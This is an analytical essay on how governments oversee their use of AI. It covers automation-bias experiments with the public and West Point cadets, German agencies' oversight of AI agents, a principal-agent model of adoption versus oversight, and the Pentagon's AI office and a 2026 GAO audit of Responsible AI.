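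Schmitz and Bryson are more optimistic, arguing that responsibility need not disappear when a bureaucracy uses AI. They call the places where it does disappear "ethics sinks" and blame them on decisions about how to design the technology and the institution. They would keep clear lines of human responsibility and introduce AI only where the staff who work with it can verify that it is working correctly. This is a good standard, but setting it does not show that staff can meet it, and Green disputes that they can.

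Even a poor reviewer may be better than none if the agency would have used the system anyway, because a person who catches one error in five still spares some people a wrong decision. So Green's second objection depends on whether the promise of human review leads governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. *Loomis* suggests that it can, because the court relied on judges' discretion when it allowed COMPAS. But Green supports the claim with individual cases, which cannot show how often this happens.

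He also argues that some uses would be unjust even if the reviewer never made a mistake. Better checking doesn't address the objection that police facial recognition expands surveillance. That objection is about what governments should be allowed to do, which experiments on reviewers can't settle.

### Experiments on people who check machines

Researchers can more easily test whether people can do the checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. (Horowitz also developed adoption capacity theory.) Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

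Horowitz and Kahn found, as they expected, that people's reliance on AI depended on how much they knew about it. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. An agency that gives its staff a one-hour introduction to a new tool could therefore make them worse reviewers by replacing their suspicion with misplaced confidence. However, the study compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone through a course.

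Kahn and colleagues later repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant first practiced on five aircraft, with feedback, and learned to look at the wing's taper, the shape of its tip, and the tail. They then completed ten scored rounds, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. Participants gave an answer and then, in most rounds, saw a recommendation, which could be right or wrong. The researchers varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to work out the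 correct answer.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was correct | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The top two rows are shares of all rounds analyzed, including those in which the AI's advice was right. The bottom row covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and performance in practice. By either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often.

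The middle row shows what the researchers call "algorithm aversion," meaning unjustified distrust of a machine. It hardly differs between the groups. This number deserves less weight because the researchers counted anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer simply because they are confident in it.

The cadets also responded more to information about testing. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 percent of the time otherwise, while the description made almost no difference to the public. This is encouraging if the description is true, but in the experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A reviewer who responds as the cadets did could therefore also be misled by a vendor who exaggerated its testing.

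These results support the idea that training can improve calibration, or trusting a system about as much as its accuracy warrants. They don't show which training, if any, made the difference. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 percent in practice, while the public scored 52 percent, about what guessing would produce. The cadets also knew more about AI, but neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted automation bias once the researchers accounted for each person's group. Military education in general may help, or West Point may attract people who don't change their minds easily. The surveys were also three years apart, and the public answered in 2022, before much of its experience with AI chatbots.

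The experiment also tested cadets rather than officers in combat. They took a twelve-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, with no enemy and no commander waiting for an answer. They gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, which is the kind of safeguard Green considers promising, but many real systems show their recommendation first. The experiment measured only whether people acted on bad advice, not how often they would fail to notice a danger because the system had raised no alert.

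In an experiment on another kind of public decision, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias, and a second experiment repeated that result. But participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether they were told it came from an algorithm or a person.

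*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers in an experiment with a mock predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers might well correct a mistake they recognized, but they would be much less likely to notice when the system's recommendations reflected their own prejudices.

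In the experiments, how well people oversee algorithms varies with the people, the task and the kind of error, so the results don't support a blanket claim that people cannot do it. This variation is a good reason for an agency to test its own reviewers on its own system, as Green recommends.

### Why periodic approval suits AI agents poorly

The reviewer discussed so far judges one output at a time. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps and chooses many of them itself. It might read a citizen's inquiry, look up a file in one department's database, update a record in another's and send a reply. A person who sees only the reply has not reviewed the file lookup or the record update.

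For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) about how they oversee digital projects. Separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto a project. The staff building a system consulted these units when something changed, for example when they started a project, processed a new kind of data, moved from a trial to an internal prototype, or added a feature. Once a unit approved, oversight generally stopped until the next such change. Few of the agencies had AI-specific rules on logging or oversight, and only one official knew of an AI oversight body with formal authority in their agency.

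This arrangement works tolerably well for software that behaves the same way every day. But an agent may do something important between approvals, because it can take a new series of steps without anyone adding a feature or changing the project. Consulting the oversight unit about each step would be impractical. An agent that handled 200 cases a day in ten steps each would take 2,000 actions, and a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need almost 17 hours. Agents also work across departments, so the unit that approved access to one database may not see what the agent does in the next.

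Schmitz and colleagues recommend continuous oversight, with much of the responsibility moving to the departments that use the agents and some staying at the center. Staff who know the work are better placed to notice that an agent has misread a benefit rule. But officials said that digital skills outside the specialist units were generally low and workloads often very high, so the people who would take on this oversight may lack the skills and time to do it.

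Independence had drawbacks in these agencies too. Several officials described relations between project teams and compliance units as adversarial, and some said that teams censored themselves or reduced a project's scope before asking for approval. Those who had worked in mixed groups, where compliance experts helped run the project, reported better results. Such a group may catch problems earlier, but its members also gain a stake in the project's success, so an agency would still want an outside audit.

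Six interviews cannot show how common any of this is, even in Germany, and the officials all came from an AI course that the lead researcher coordinated. They were describing the oversight of digital projects in general, so the conclusions about AI agents are partly predictions. Still, the mismatch in timing is hard to avoid. An agency that wants to oversee an AI agent needs a log of the agent's actions, someone who regularly checks a sample of them, and a rule that the agent must wait for a person's approval before doing anything difficult to undo.

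## The argument that fast adopters oversee well, and the argument against it

Logs, regular sampling and approval rules cost money, and an agency has to find people to run them. Some writers think this comes more easily to an agency that adopts AI quickly, because adopting AI has already given it much of what oversight requires. Their case has four premises:

- Adoption and oversight draw on the same staff, data and leaders.
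- People refuse to use tools they don't trust, so an agency that wants its staff to use a tool has a reason to test it.
- Using a system teaches an organization how it fails.
- AI tools can help overseers do their own work.

Each of these is at least partly true, but each can also fail in a way that leaves an agency using a lot of AI with little idea how well it works.

### Shared staff, data and leaders

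The argument that adoption and oversight draw on the same resources comes mainly from *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025), an essay for the research nonprofit Forethought. Vaintrob worries that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in using AI, and that a government without experience of the technology will struggle to supervise the companies that make it. She also thinks hasty adoption could backfire, so she looks for "win-win" measures that would make adoption both faster and safer, mainly hiring technical staff, simplifying purchasing and repairing the government's data systems. An engineer on staff can build a tool, notice when a vendor is overcharging, and test the vendor's product independently.

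But agencies have few engineers who can both launch and test AI systems. Vaintrob cites figures showing that private-sector job listings are four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that the gap is widening. When a launch and a proper test need the same engineers, the launch is likely to take priority, because it is usually the only one with a date that the agency's head has announced.

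Vaintrob proposes adopting AI gradually, so that agencies can use the time saved by early tools to manage later ones. A tool that saves 1,000 staff hours a month frees about six full-time people, who could become testers. But the agency could also give them more cases to process or eliminate their jobs, and neither would improve oversight. Vaintrob lists in-house testing capacity as a separate investment that needs its own staff and computing power, so she doesn't seem to expect adoption alone to produce it.

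Some agencies have no technical staff to share. In *AI in government*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Lewis (2026) points out that federal agencies outsource most of their IT work and tend to let vendors define the problem too. Lewis expects institutions that can already define problems and hold people accountable to benefit most from AI, while the rest "automate their dysfunction more quickly."

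If she is right, good adoption and good oversight will often appear together because competent agencies are good at both. But a weak agency pushed to adopt faster would get more AI without the competence that made the other agencies successful.

The same official can also lead both adoption and oversight. An official who can push a reluctant department to adopt a tool can also order the department to stop using it, which a junior tester can't do. But if her reputation depends on the tool's success, she has a reason to avoid finding out how often it fails.

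### Whether people insist on tools they can trust

The Pentagon itself used to make the argument about trust, in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, gave a practical reason for safety when she presented the department's AI adoption strategy in 2023. "Safety is critical because unsafe systems are ineffective systems," she said, according to Joint Base San Antonio. On this view, soldiers who see a tool fail will stop using it, so an office that wants them to keep using it has to find and fix the tool's faults. Vaintrob adds that clear safety policies can lead cautious agencies to use more AI.

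However, people can trust a tool that nobody has tested. A chatbot writes fluently whether or not it is right, and staff may mistake its fluency for competence. An agency can tell its staff that a tool is well tested, which takes less work than testing it and, judging by the West Point cadets, may make them more willing to follow its advice. It can also order them to use a tool whether or not they trust it.

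A defender of the doctrine could reply that staff will eventually notice a tool's mistakes, which is plausible when the mistakes are easy to see. If a tool gives the wrong room number for a meeting, whoever goes there will know within minutes. But if it leaves the most important paragraph out of its summary of a 300-page file, the summary still looks complete, and the reader asked for it because she had no time to read the file. Users can't press an agency to fix mistakes they don't see, and those are the mistakes for which it most needs testers.

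The Pentagon has since changed its position on what adoption requires. The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy of January 9 asserts that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," meaning the risks of systems that don't do quite what people intend. The strategy also lists testing among the "blockers" to remove, a point Secretary Hegseth repeated in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. If wanting adoption reliably gave leaders a reason to test, these leaders should have been especially keen on testing. The change doesn't prove that the earlier doctrine was wrong, however, since users may still abandon untested tools.

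### Learning from use

Some faults appear only after an agency starts using a system. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic. It may perform poorly on claims involving long COVID, a fault nobody could have tested for in 2019.

Vaintrob therefore argues that gradual adoption is much safer than a sudden expansion, because it lets an agency test and adjust its systems repeatedly. Lewis recommends starting with pilots in lower-risk work, such as cleaning data, searching documents or tracking the status of a process, where an agency can also test its rules for governing AI. The Pentagon's strategy calls for a faster approach of giving operators AI tools, collecting their feedback within days, and using failures to speed up learning.

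But an organization learns only from the errors that somebody notices and records. If an agency's AI system flags 100 of 10,000 benefit claims as possible fraud, and investigators find that 70 of the 100 are fraudulent, the agency learns that 30 were false alarms, which sounds respectable. It learns nothing about the 9,900 claims the system didn't flag, even if it uses the system this way for ten years.

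Suppose the agency then picks 300 of the unflagged claims at random, investigates them, and finds six frauds. That 2 percent rate suggests the system missed roughly 200 frauds while catching 70. To discover this, the agency had to deliberately spend investigators' time on claims that looked fine.

The lessons staff learn from using a model can also go out of date. The Pentagon wants to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Staff who have spent months learning where one model goes wrong can't assume that its replacement will go wrong in the same places. Much of their experience is lost unless someone has recorded the old failures as test cases and runs them on each new model.

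Experience can even make people less careful. Vaintrob warns that steady adoption might desensitize officials to the risks of AI, or make them want more automation than the government can safely handle. An official who has used a tool for a year without a known disaster will naturally worry about it less. This is reasonable if someone has been looking for errors, but if nobody has, errors may have gone unreported or been ignored.

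Lewis's account of how agencies moved to cloud computing, renting computing power and storage from vendors, gives some support to both sides. Agencies made uneven choices about vendors and security in the first wave, but they learned, and progress sped up once they had clearer divisions of responsibility, more flexible contracts and better training. By then, however, many depended on a single vendor, which still limits what they can do.

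### AI as an aid to overseers

Caputo, a law professor, argues that American government has been caught in a "capability-accountability trap" since 1887. The government needed experts to regulate railroads, and later drugs and air pollution, but judges, legislators and the public couldn't tell whether the experts' reasoning was sound. So the law came to require agencies to keep records, give reasons and follow procedures, which a judge can check without understanding the science.

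These procedures have themselves become a burden. Caputo cites a recent revision of the federal air quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 public comments and write a 200-page introduction.

He argues that AI could get the government out of the trap by making its decisions cheaper to understand. A congressional aide could ask an AI system which assumptions an agency's cost estimate depends on, and how the conclusion would change under different ones. An agency could sort 700,000 comments into groups by the objection they raise and answer each group. In disability claims, a court that corrects one human adjudicator does little about the thousands of others, whereas a correction to an AI system they all use would reach every case. (So would a new mistake, of course.)

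Caputo is most hopeful about AI in routine decisions that apply fixed criteria to individual cases. He is more cautious about technical rules, since AI can't remove scientific uncertainty. He sees the greatest danger in decisions that trade one value against another, such as how quickly patients should get a drug whose safety is uncertain. AI could make these political choices look like neutral calculations.

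One objection is that the AI tools doing the checking also need checking. Suppose an agency's system produces 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A second AI system that catches 80 percent of the errors leaves ten. But if the second system is built on the same model as the first, it may accept the same wrong answers. If it catches only 20 percent of the errors, 40 remain, and staff may be less likely to find them because those answers have passed a check. The agency can't know which case applies until people check a sample by hand.

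Caputo accepts much of this. He expects hallucination and automation bias to cause problems, and notes that an agency could design a chatbot to explain its proposals in a flattering way. Vendors could also gain power over agencies that depend on their tools. He would require agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. It would record what the system is for, how the agency tested it, how often it fails, who is responsible for it and what has changed since the last version. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard, a rule Caputo calls "deference to audit." This would give agencies a legal reason to do the audits, but they would still need competent people to do them.

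Caputo also concedes that AI can't make anyone want to oversee an agency. Some legislators would rather not look closely, perhaps because they want to blame the agency later.

Caputo's argument also falls short of the claim about fast adopters, because it supports quick adoption by the overseers rather than by the agencies they oversee. AI can help Congress or the courts only if they adopt it, and an agency's own speed doesn't give them better tools. That speed may even put them further behind, if the agency uses AI to make more decisions and write longer justifications while its overseers still read everything themselves.

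### Two Brazilian control offices

Two offices in Brazil's Federal District, the region around the capital, offer a small test of that idea because their job is to check other officials. One handles disciplinary cases in the health department, and the other reviews contracts, payments and programs in the economic development department. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) reports what happened after their staff took a 20-hour course on using AI.

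The offices had no budget for AI, so staff used the free versions of commercial chatbots and gave them the relevant laws. A typical user in the disciplinary office described a legal question without names or case numbers, got an outline of the legal reasoning, and added the facts of the case outside the chatbot. A person had to review every draft before the office issued it.

| | Disciplinary office, 2023 to 2024 | Contracts and spending office, 2024 to 2025 |
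|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 17.9 to 14.7 days (down 18.2%) | 34 to 17 days (down 50%) |
| Cases processed | 1,752 to 1,581 | 256 to 336 |
| Main increase in output | Advisory notices, 28 to 214 | Technical reports, 66 to 122 |

The 122 technical reports produced 286 formal recommendations to managers. If these numbers reflect better oversight, that is an impressive result for free software and a short course.

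It's hard to know whether they do. The study has no comparison group, and both offices got a new leader and reorganized their work at about the same time, as Gomes acknowledges. Gomes was also not a neutral observer. He discloses that he was the new leader, and that he had developed the training method, taught the course, and signed one of the two official reports that supplied the data.

Two details further weaken the disciplinary office's result. The office processed about 10 percent fewer cases in the year it became faster, so each case may have spent less time waiting. The local school of government approved the course only in July 2024, more than halfway through the year. The course can't explain any improvement before then, although staff may already have been using AI.

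The biggest gap is that Gomes measured the amount and speed of the offices' work but not its accuracy. As evidence that quality held up, he cites the number of documents the disciplinary office wrote per case, which barely changed (2.78, against 2.77 before). That measure would count an inaccurate document the same as an accurate one. The statement that the office had no AI-related problems comes from its own report. Managers can ignore the other office's recommendations, and Gomes estimates the financial value of those recommendations with a model instead of tracking their results.

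An outside auditor could learn much more by taking 50 technical reports from before the change and 50 from after, hiding the dates, and checking each against the original files. For now, the study is decent evidence that overseers with little money can adopt AI quickly, but weak evidence that doing so improves their oversight.

### A model of an office with two jobs

The disagreement over shared resources has a simple mathematical form in economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer gives someone several tasks but can measure only some of them. In its leading example, teachers who are paid according to their students' scores on tests of basic skills may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

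A simplified version of the model, which leaves out risk and errors of measurement, fits an office that both adopts AI and oversees it. The office puts effort a into adoption and effort o into oversight. It receives a reward w_a for each unit of adoption effort and w_o for each unit of oversight effort. The rewards could be money, promotion, praise from above or professional pride. The office chooses a and o to maximize

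w_a·a + w_o·o − ½(a² + o² + 2k·a·o)

The part after the minus sign is the cost of the effort. The number k, which must lie between −1 and 1, represents how adoption and oversight affect each other's cost. If k is positive, more adoption makes each extra unit of oversight more costly, so the two are substitutes, as when both need the same engineers in the same week. If k is negative, they are complements, as when the records that staff cleaned up to build a system also make it easier to check.

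The office increases each kind of effort until the next unit would cost as much as it earns. This gives two equations, w_a = a + k·o and w_o = o + k·a, and solving them for oversight gives

o = (w_o − k·w_a)/(1 − k²)

Suppose that leaders raise the reward for adoption from 1 to 1.25 and change nothing else. The table shows how much effort goes into oversight before and after. Where the formula gives a negative number, the table shows zero, because effort can't be negative.

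| How the jobs interact | Reward for oversight (w_o) | Oversight when w_a = 1 | Oversight when w_a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0 |
| They are unrelated (k = 0) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| They help each other (k = −0.4) | 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| They compete (k = 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They are unrelated (k = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They help each other (k = −0.4) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

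The same push for adoption eliminates oversight in the first row and increases it by about a tenth in the third. Whether fast adopters oversee well therefore depends largely on the sign of k, and also on whether anyone rewards oversight. When nobody does, oversight happens only as a by-product of adoption, and only if work on one job helps with the other.

Leaders can protect oversight even if the jobs compete, but they have to raise the reward for oversight by k times the increase in the reward for adoption, which in the first row means from 0.5 to 0.6. An employer may be unable to measure the neglected task well enough to reward it, which is why Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about the problem. It is much easier to count the people who opened a chatbot than to judge how carefully someone looked for its errors, because a tester who finds nothing may be lazy or may be testing a good system.

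When an employer can't reward one task, it can use pay to encourage that task only by weakening the reward for the other. Suppose the government values a unit of each effort at 1, measures adoption perfectly, and leaves oversight to the office's own sense of duty. In the simplified model, the best reward for adoption is 1 − k, provided the office still does some oversight. That is 0.6 if the jobs compete (k = 0.4) and 1.4 if they help each other (k = −0.4). So people who disagree about k will give opposite advice about how hard to push for adoption, even if they care about oversight equally.

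Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer divide the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and someone else the rest. For AI, this would mean rewarding one team for getting systems into use while another team tests them and gets no extra reward for speed. The advice suits tasks that compete for the same person's attention. If doing one job helps with the other, splitting them loses that benefit, because the testers no longer pick up what the builders learned about the data.

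All four premises fit this model. Clean records, good logs, and documented experience lower k, while a shortage of engineers raises it. Users who refuse untested tools raise the reward for oversight, and AI tools that help with checking reduce the resources it requires. The value of k can also change over time. Adoption may help an agency's oversight over five years of hiring and cleaning up data, but hinder it in the last month before a launch.

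### Raising the reward for adoption at the Pentagon

The Defense Department's January strategy is an example of leaders raising w_a. The department accounts for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, by Vaintrob's figures. The strategy sets up seven leading projects, including GenAI.mil, and tells the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how fast those projects deploy AI. The office must also rank a wider group of AI efforts by speed and impact, with monthly reports to the deputy secretary. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

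The strategy also calls for deciding which AI efforts to fund or drop mainly by measuring how much people use the systems and how much the systems contribute to the mission. Measuring contribution could reward some oversight, since a tool that misleads its users shouldn't contribute much. But usage is far easier to measure, and if the measure of contribution is vague, managers will probably focus on increasing usage.

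The department asks for benchmarks that measure whether models answer objectively, and plans to use them in deciding what to buy. But a model could do well on these benchmarks and still misidentify vehicles in satellite images.

None of this shows the sign of k at the Pentagon. If adoption and oversight help each other there, the strategy should improve oversight even though that isn't its aim. If they compete, the strategy corresponds to the table's first row, where a large increase in the reward for speed, with no matching increase for finding faults, reduces oversight to zero.

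### Slowness is not oversight

Even if these objections are right, slow agencies are not necessarily careful. An agency may take six months to approve a system because it is testing it, or because the request waits a month on each of six desks. In the second case, nobody has learned anything about the system by the end.

The same result holds in the model. If adoption and oversight compete (k = 0.4) and the reward for oversight is 0.5, cutting the reward for adoption from 1 to 0.5 raises oversight from 0.12 to 0.36. If nobody rewards oversight, the same cut produces no oversight, because people who spend less time on adoption have no reason to spend more time checking anything.

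A slow agency also keeps using its old methods. Lewis describes federal retirement records that staff still fetch by hand from underground storage in Boyers, Pennsylvania. Old methods produce errors too, and agencies don't always know how often. Caputo notes that people denied benefits often get a form letter that doesn't fully explain why, which makes it harder to spot a mistake and appeal.

A new AI system should therefore be compared with the process it would replace. Suppose caseworkers wrongly deny 8 applicants in 100, and would wrongly deny 5 in 100 with the help of an AI tool. At 100,000 decisions a year, each year of delay means 3,000 more wrong denials. If the tool would instead raise the rate from 5 to 8, each year of delay prevents 3,000. An agency that has measured neither rate can't tell whether delay is reducing wrong denials.

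Slow agencies may not stay slow. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that where responsibility for AI is unclear, agencies tend to swing between using it too little and experimenting without control. The article is conceptual and presents no new data, but Vaintrob describes how this could happen. Pressure to automate builds while an agency waits. Then a crisis or a new administration makes AI urgent, and the agency cuts corners on testing and security. By then the systems may be more powerful, and the agency will have less experience and less bargaining power with the companies that sell them. Vaintrob adds that agencies drop burdensome safeguards when they lack the capacity to comply, which is most likely in a crisis.

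This forecast doesn't show that adopting AI faster now would prevent a rush later, and Vaintrob thinks early adoption could increase demand for more. It is still a good reason for a slow agency to prepare. Vaintrob suggests lining up AI experts whom the government could borrow at short notice, and testing tools before anyone urgently needs them. An agency could do both without deploying any new systems, and it would learn more about AI's failures than by leaving the request unanswered.

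## Centralization: one office that can decide, and one that can check

An agency that wants to prepare for AI, or to expand its use, needs somebody who can make its departments cooperate. Governments often respond by centralizing, which means giving a few people or one office the right to make decisions. With AI, this can mean the authority to put a system into use everywhere or the authority to test every system and stop the bad ones, and an organization can centralize either without the other.

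American drug regulation combines central checking with scattered decisions. Hundreds of companies choose which drugs to develop, and a single agency, the FDA, decides whether each drug can be sold. The opposite happens when a minister orders every department to use a chatbot and leaves each one to check the chatbot's answers.

### How each kind works

A central office with authority to deploy AI can override refusals. Suppose an AI team wants the Navy's maintenance records and the Navy won't share them. The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 lets the Chief Digital and AI Office order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses the office's request has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can settle the matter or take it to the deputy secretary.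 The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

These powers are a good way to end pointless delays. But some refusals are sensible, since the people who keep a set of records may know that half of it is wrong. The seven-day rule requires an explanation only when they refuse.

A central office for checking AI systems helps mostly by doing work once that each unit would otherwise have to do for itself. It keeps a register of the systems in use, so it knows what to test. It writes one standard, so that test results from the Navy and the Air Force are comparable. It also employs specialists whom no single unit could keep busy. If a proper test takes a team four weeks and a unit buys one system a year, the unit's own testers would be idle for eleven months. A team that served twelve units would work almost all year, and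 by the twelfth test it would know how the other eleven systems had failed. The team would still need the power to stop a system, or quick access to someone who has that power.

Some tools that speed up AI adoption can also help with oversight. An order to release data can help testers as much as developers. If everyone reaches a model through one site, as with the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, one order can also switch it off for everyone. Central deployment can therefore make oversight easier, if someone is assigned to do it.

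### Ten agencies, one model or ten

Suppose ten agencies need an AI model for the same task, and each model on the market has a 2 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. The agencies can share one model or choose ten different ones whose flaws are independent.

The expected number of agencies with a flawed model is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, whether the ten use separate models or share one. With separate models, the chance that at least one agency has a flawed model is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Sharing a model lowers that chance to 2 percent, but any flaw then affects all ten agencies at once.

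Suppose there is also an overseer with 1,000 hours for testing. Assume that testing one model for 1,000 hours would uncover a serious flaw 90 percent of the time, that testing it for 100 hours would uncover the flaw 30 percent of the time, and that the agencies fix whatever the overseer finds.

| | One shared model | Ten separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of agencies with a flaw, no testing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
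| Chance that at least one agency has a flaw, no testing | 2% | 18% |
| Chance that all ten have a flaw, no testing | 2% | Practically zero |
| Expected number of agencies with a flaw, after testing | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Chance that at least one agency has a flaw, after testing | 0.2% | 13% |

Testing makes the shared model look much better, because the overseer can examine one model far more deeply than ten. This advantage depends on the extra hours finding many more flaws. If 100 hours were enough to find 85 percent of flaws, separate models would leave an expected 0.03 agencies with a flaw, barely worse than the shared model's 0.02. Many people would accept that difference to avoid a failure in every agency at once.

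Ten agencies failing at once can do more harm than the same ten failing at different times over several years. When only one agency's system breaks down, the other nine may be able to lend it staff. Agencies with separate models can also easily spot some errors by comparing answers, since a disagreement means at least one model is wrong, but agencies that share a flawed model may all give the same wrong answer.

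Assuming that the separate models are independent may make them look better than they are, though. Ten agencies that buy separately may end up with ten products built on the same underlying model. The agencies would then share that model's flaws, and their overseer would still have ten products to test, which is about the worst combination.

A test of the shared model also doesn't cover everything the agencies do with it. A model that recognizes trucks in the desert may miss them in a forest, so each agency would still have to test the model on its own work. But the case for sharing a model depends mostly on having a good central tester. If nobody tests the shared model, the agencies risk failing together without becoming any safer.

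### The Pentagon's AI office, 2018 to 2026

The Pentagon gave one office authority of both kinds. In 2018 it created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which reported to the department's chief information officer and coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the department to merge the center with the chief data officer's staff, an analytics office, and the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software experts. The merged Chief Digital and AI Office started work in February 2022 and reported directly to her. According to the Congressional Research Service, Hicks later said she had wanted the office to be "empowered."

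Its duties included writing the department's AI policy and removing barriers to adopting AI. Some of those barriers would be rules, so from the start the same people were supposed to both make rules and remove them.

For a long time other parts of the department didn't know exactly what the office could decide. Hicks had asked for a charter by June 1, 2022. In an evaluation of how the office governs AI, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2024) found that the charter was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff in the administrative office that publishes policies. The inspector general had also planned to examine how the AI office acquires and develops its products, but postponed that to concentrate on the missing policies.

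On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. In his memo, he cited faster delivery and closer ties between research and operations, and supporters of the move also pointed to the closer ties. The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion." Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the force would take it to mean that AI wasn't a priority.

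Shanahan's worry has a precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, also once reported to the research and engineering chief, and senior officials reportedly thought this had reduced its influence. Congress later made the unit's director report directly to the secretary.

Both sides argued mainly about how well the department would adopt AI. The move also put the Responsible AI staff under the official in charge of developing new technology, who has an obvious interest in seeing it used.

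Five months after the demotion, the January strategy gave the office the authority over data described above, but no comparable new authority to check how well the systems work. Instead, the strategy required the office to bring the department's existing AI policies into line with the push for speed.

### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO's audit of Responsible AI at the Pentagon, published on October 14, 2026, describes a system of central guidance and decentralized execution. The department's components, such as the Army and the intelligence agencies, must find their own people to carry out the AI office's policies.

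Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division, part of the AI office, was tasked with speeding up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict if a testing rule delays a popular system, because the division then has one reason to defend the rule and another to remove it.

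Central checking needs a register, a standard and an expert team, and GAO's findings also show how far the department has them. Its register listed 378 AI uses in February 2026. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), a summary of the audit, which would leave some systems out of any sample an overseer drew from the register.

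The standard consists of six broad principles, or "tenets," from a 2021 memo, and a 2022 plan that turned them into 64 lines of effort. In April 2026, almost four years after the plan appeared, 29 of the 64 were unfinished. That count is a rough measure of progress, because it gives the same weight to naming an official as to building a monitoring tool. The tenets also don't bind anyone, which may be a more serious weakness. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo and not a department instruction.

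The department authorized ten Responsible AI positions in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but GAO found that it had filled only three by February 2026. The division's staff mostly help others instead of testing every system themselves, but helping also takes time. If three people divided the 378 listed uses equally, each would have 126 and could spend less than two working days a year on each one. With ten people, each use could get almost six days.

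The restructuring, which was meant to speed up adoption, has at least prolonged the shortage of overseers. Officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganized after its move.

### The council that stopped meeting

Decentralized execution works better if the people doing it can share what they have learned. The Pentagon created the Responsible AI Working Council for this in 2021, but officials acknowledged to GAO that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said that working together would have helped with problems they ran into during those months. For example, the Air Force had trouble finding out what others had done while it was building its own oversight structure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), another summary of the audit.

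The council seems to have lapsed because too few people had too much to do and no charter obliged them to meet. The officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks, though at least some of that was also oversight work. The timing doesn't fit a lapse caused by the push for speed. The council stopped meeting more than a year before the January 2026 strategy, and it started again in the same month that the AI office moved. It still had no charter when GAO published its audit, so it could lapse again.

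### Ten components, one system each

GAO also surveyed ten components: the five military services it chose, three defense agencies, and the commands for special operations and cyber warfare. Each answered questions about one AI system or project. The results were better than one might expect from the staffing figures.

| What the components reported | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| At least one step to apply the tenet on governance | 10 |
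| Oversight bodies set up, or started, in guidance | 9 |
| Steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Operational risks identified | 6 yes, 4 no |
| No requirements for the system that matched the tenets | 4 |

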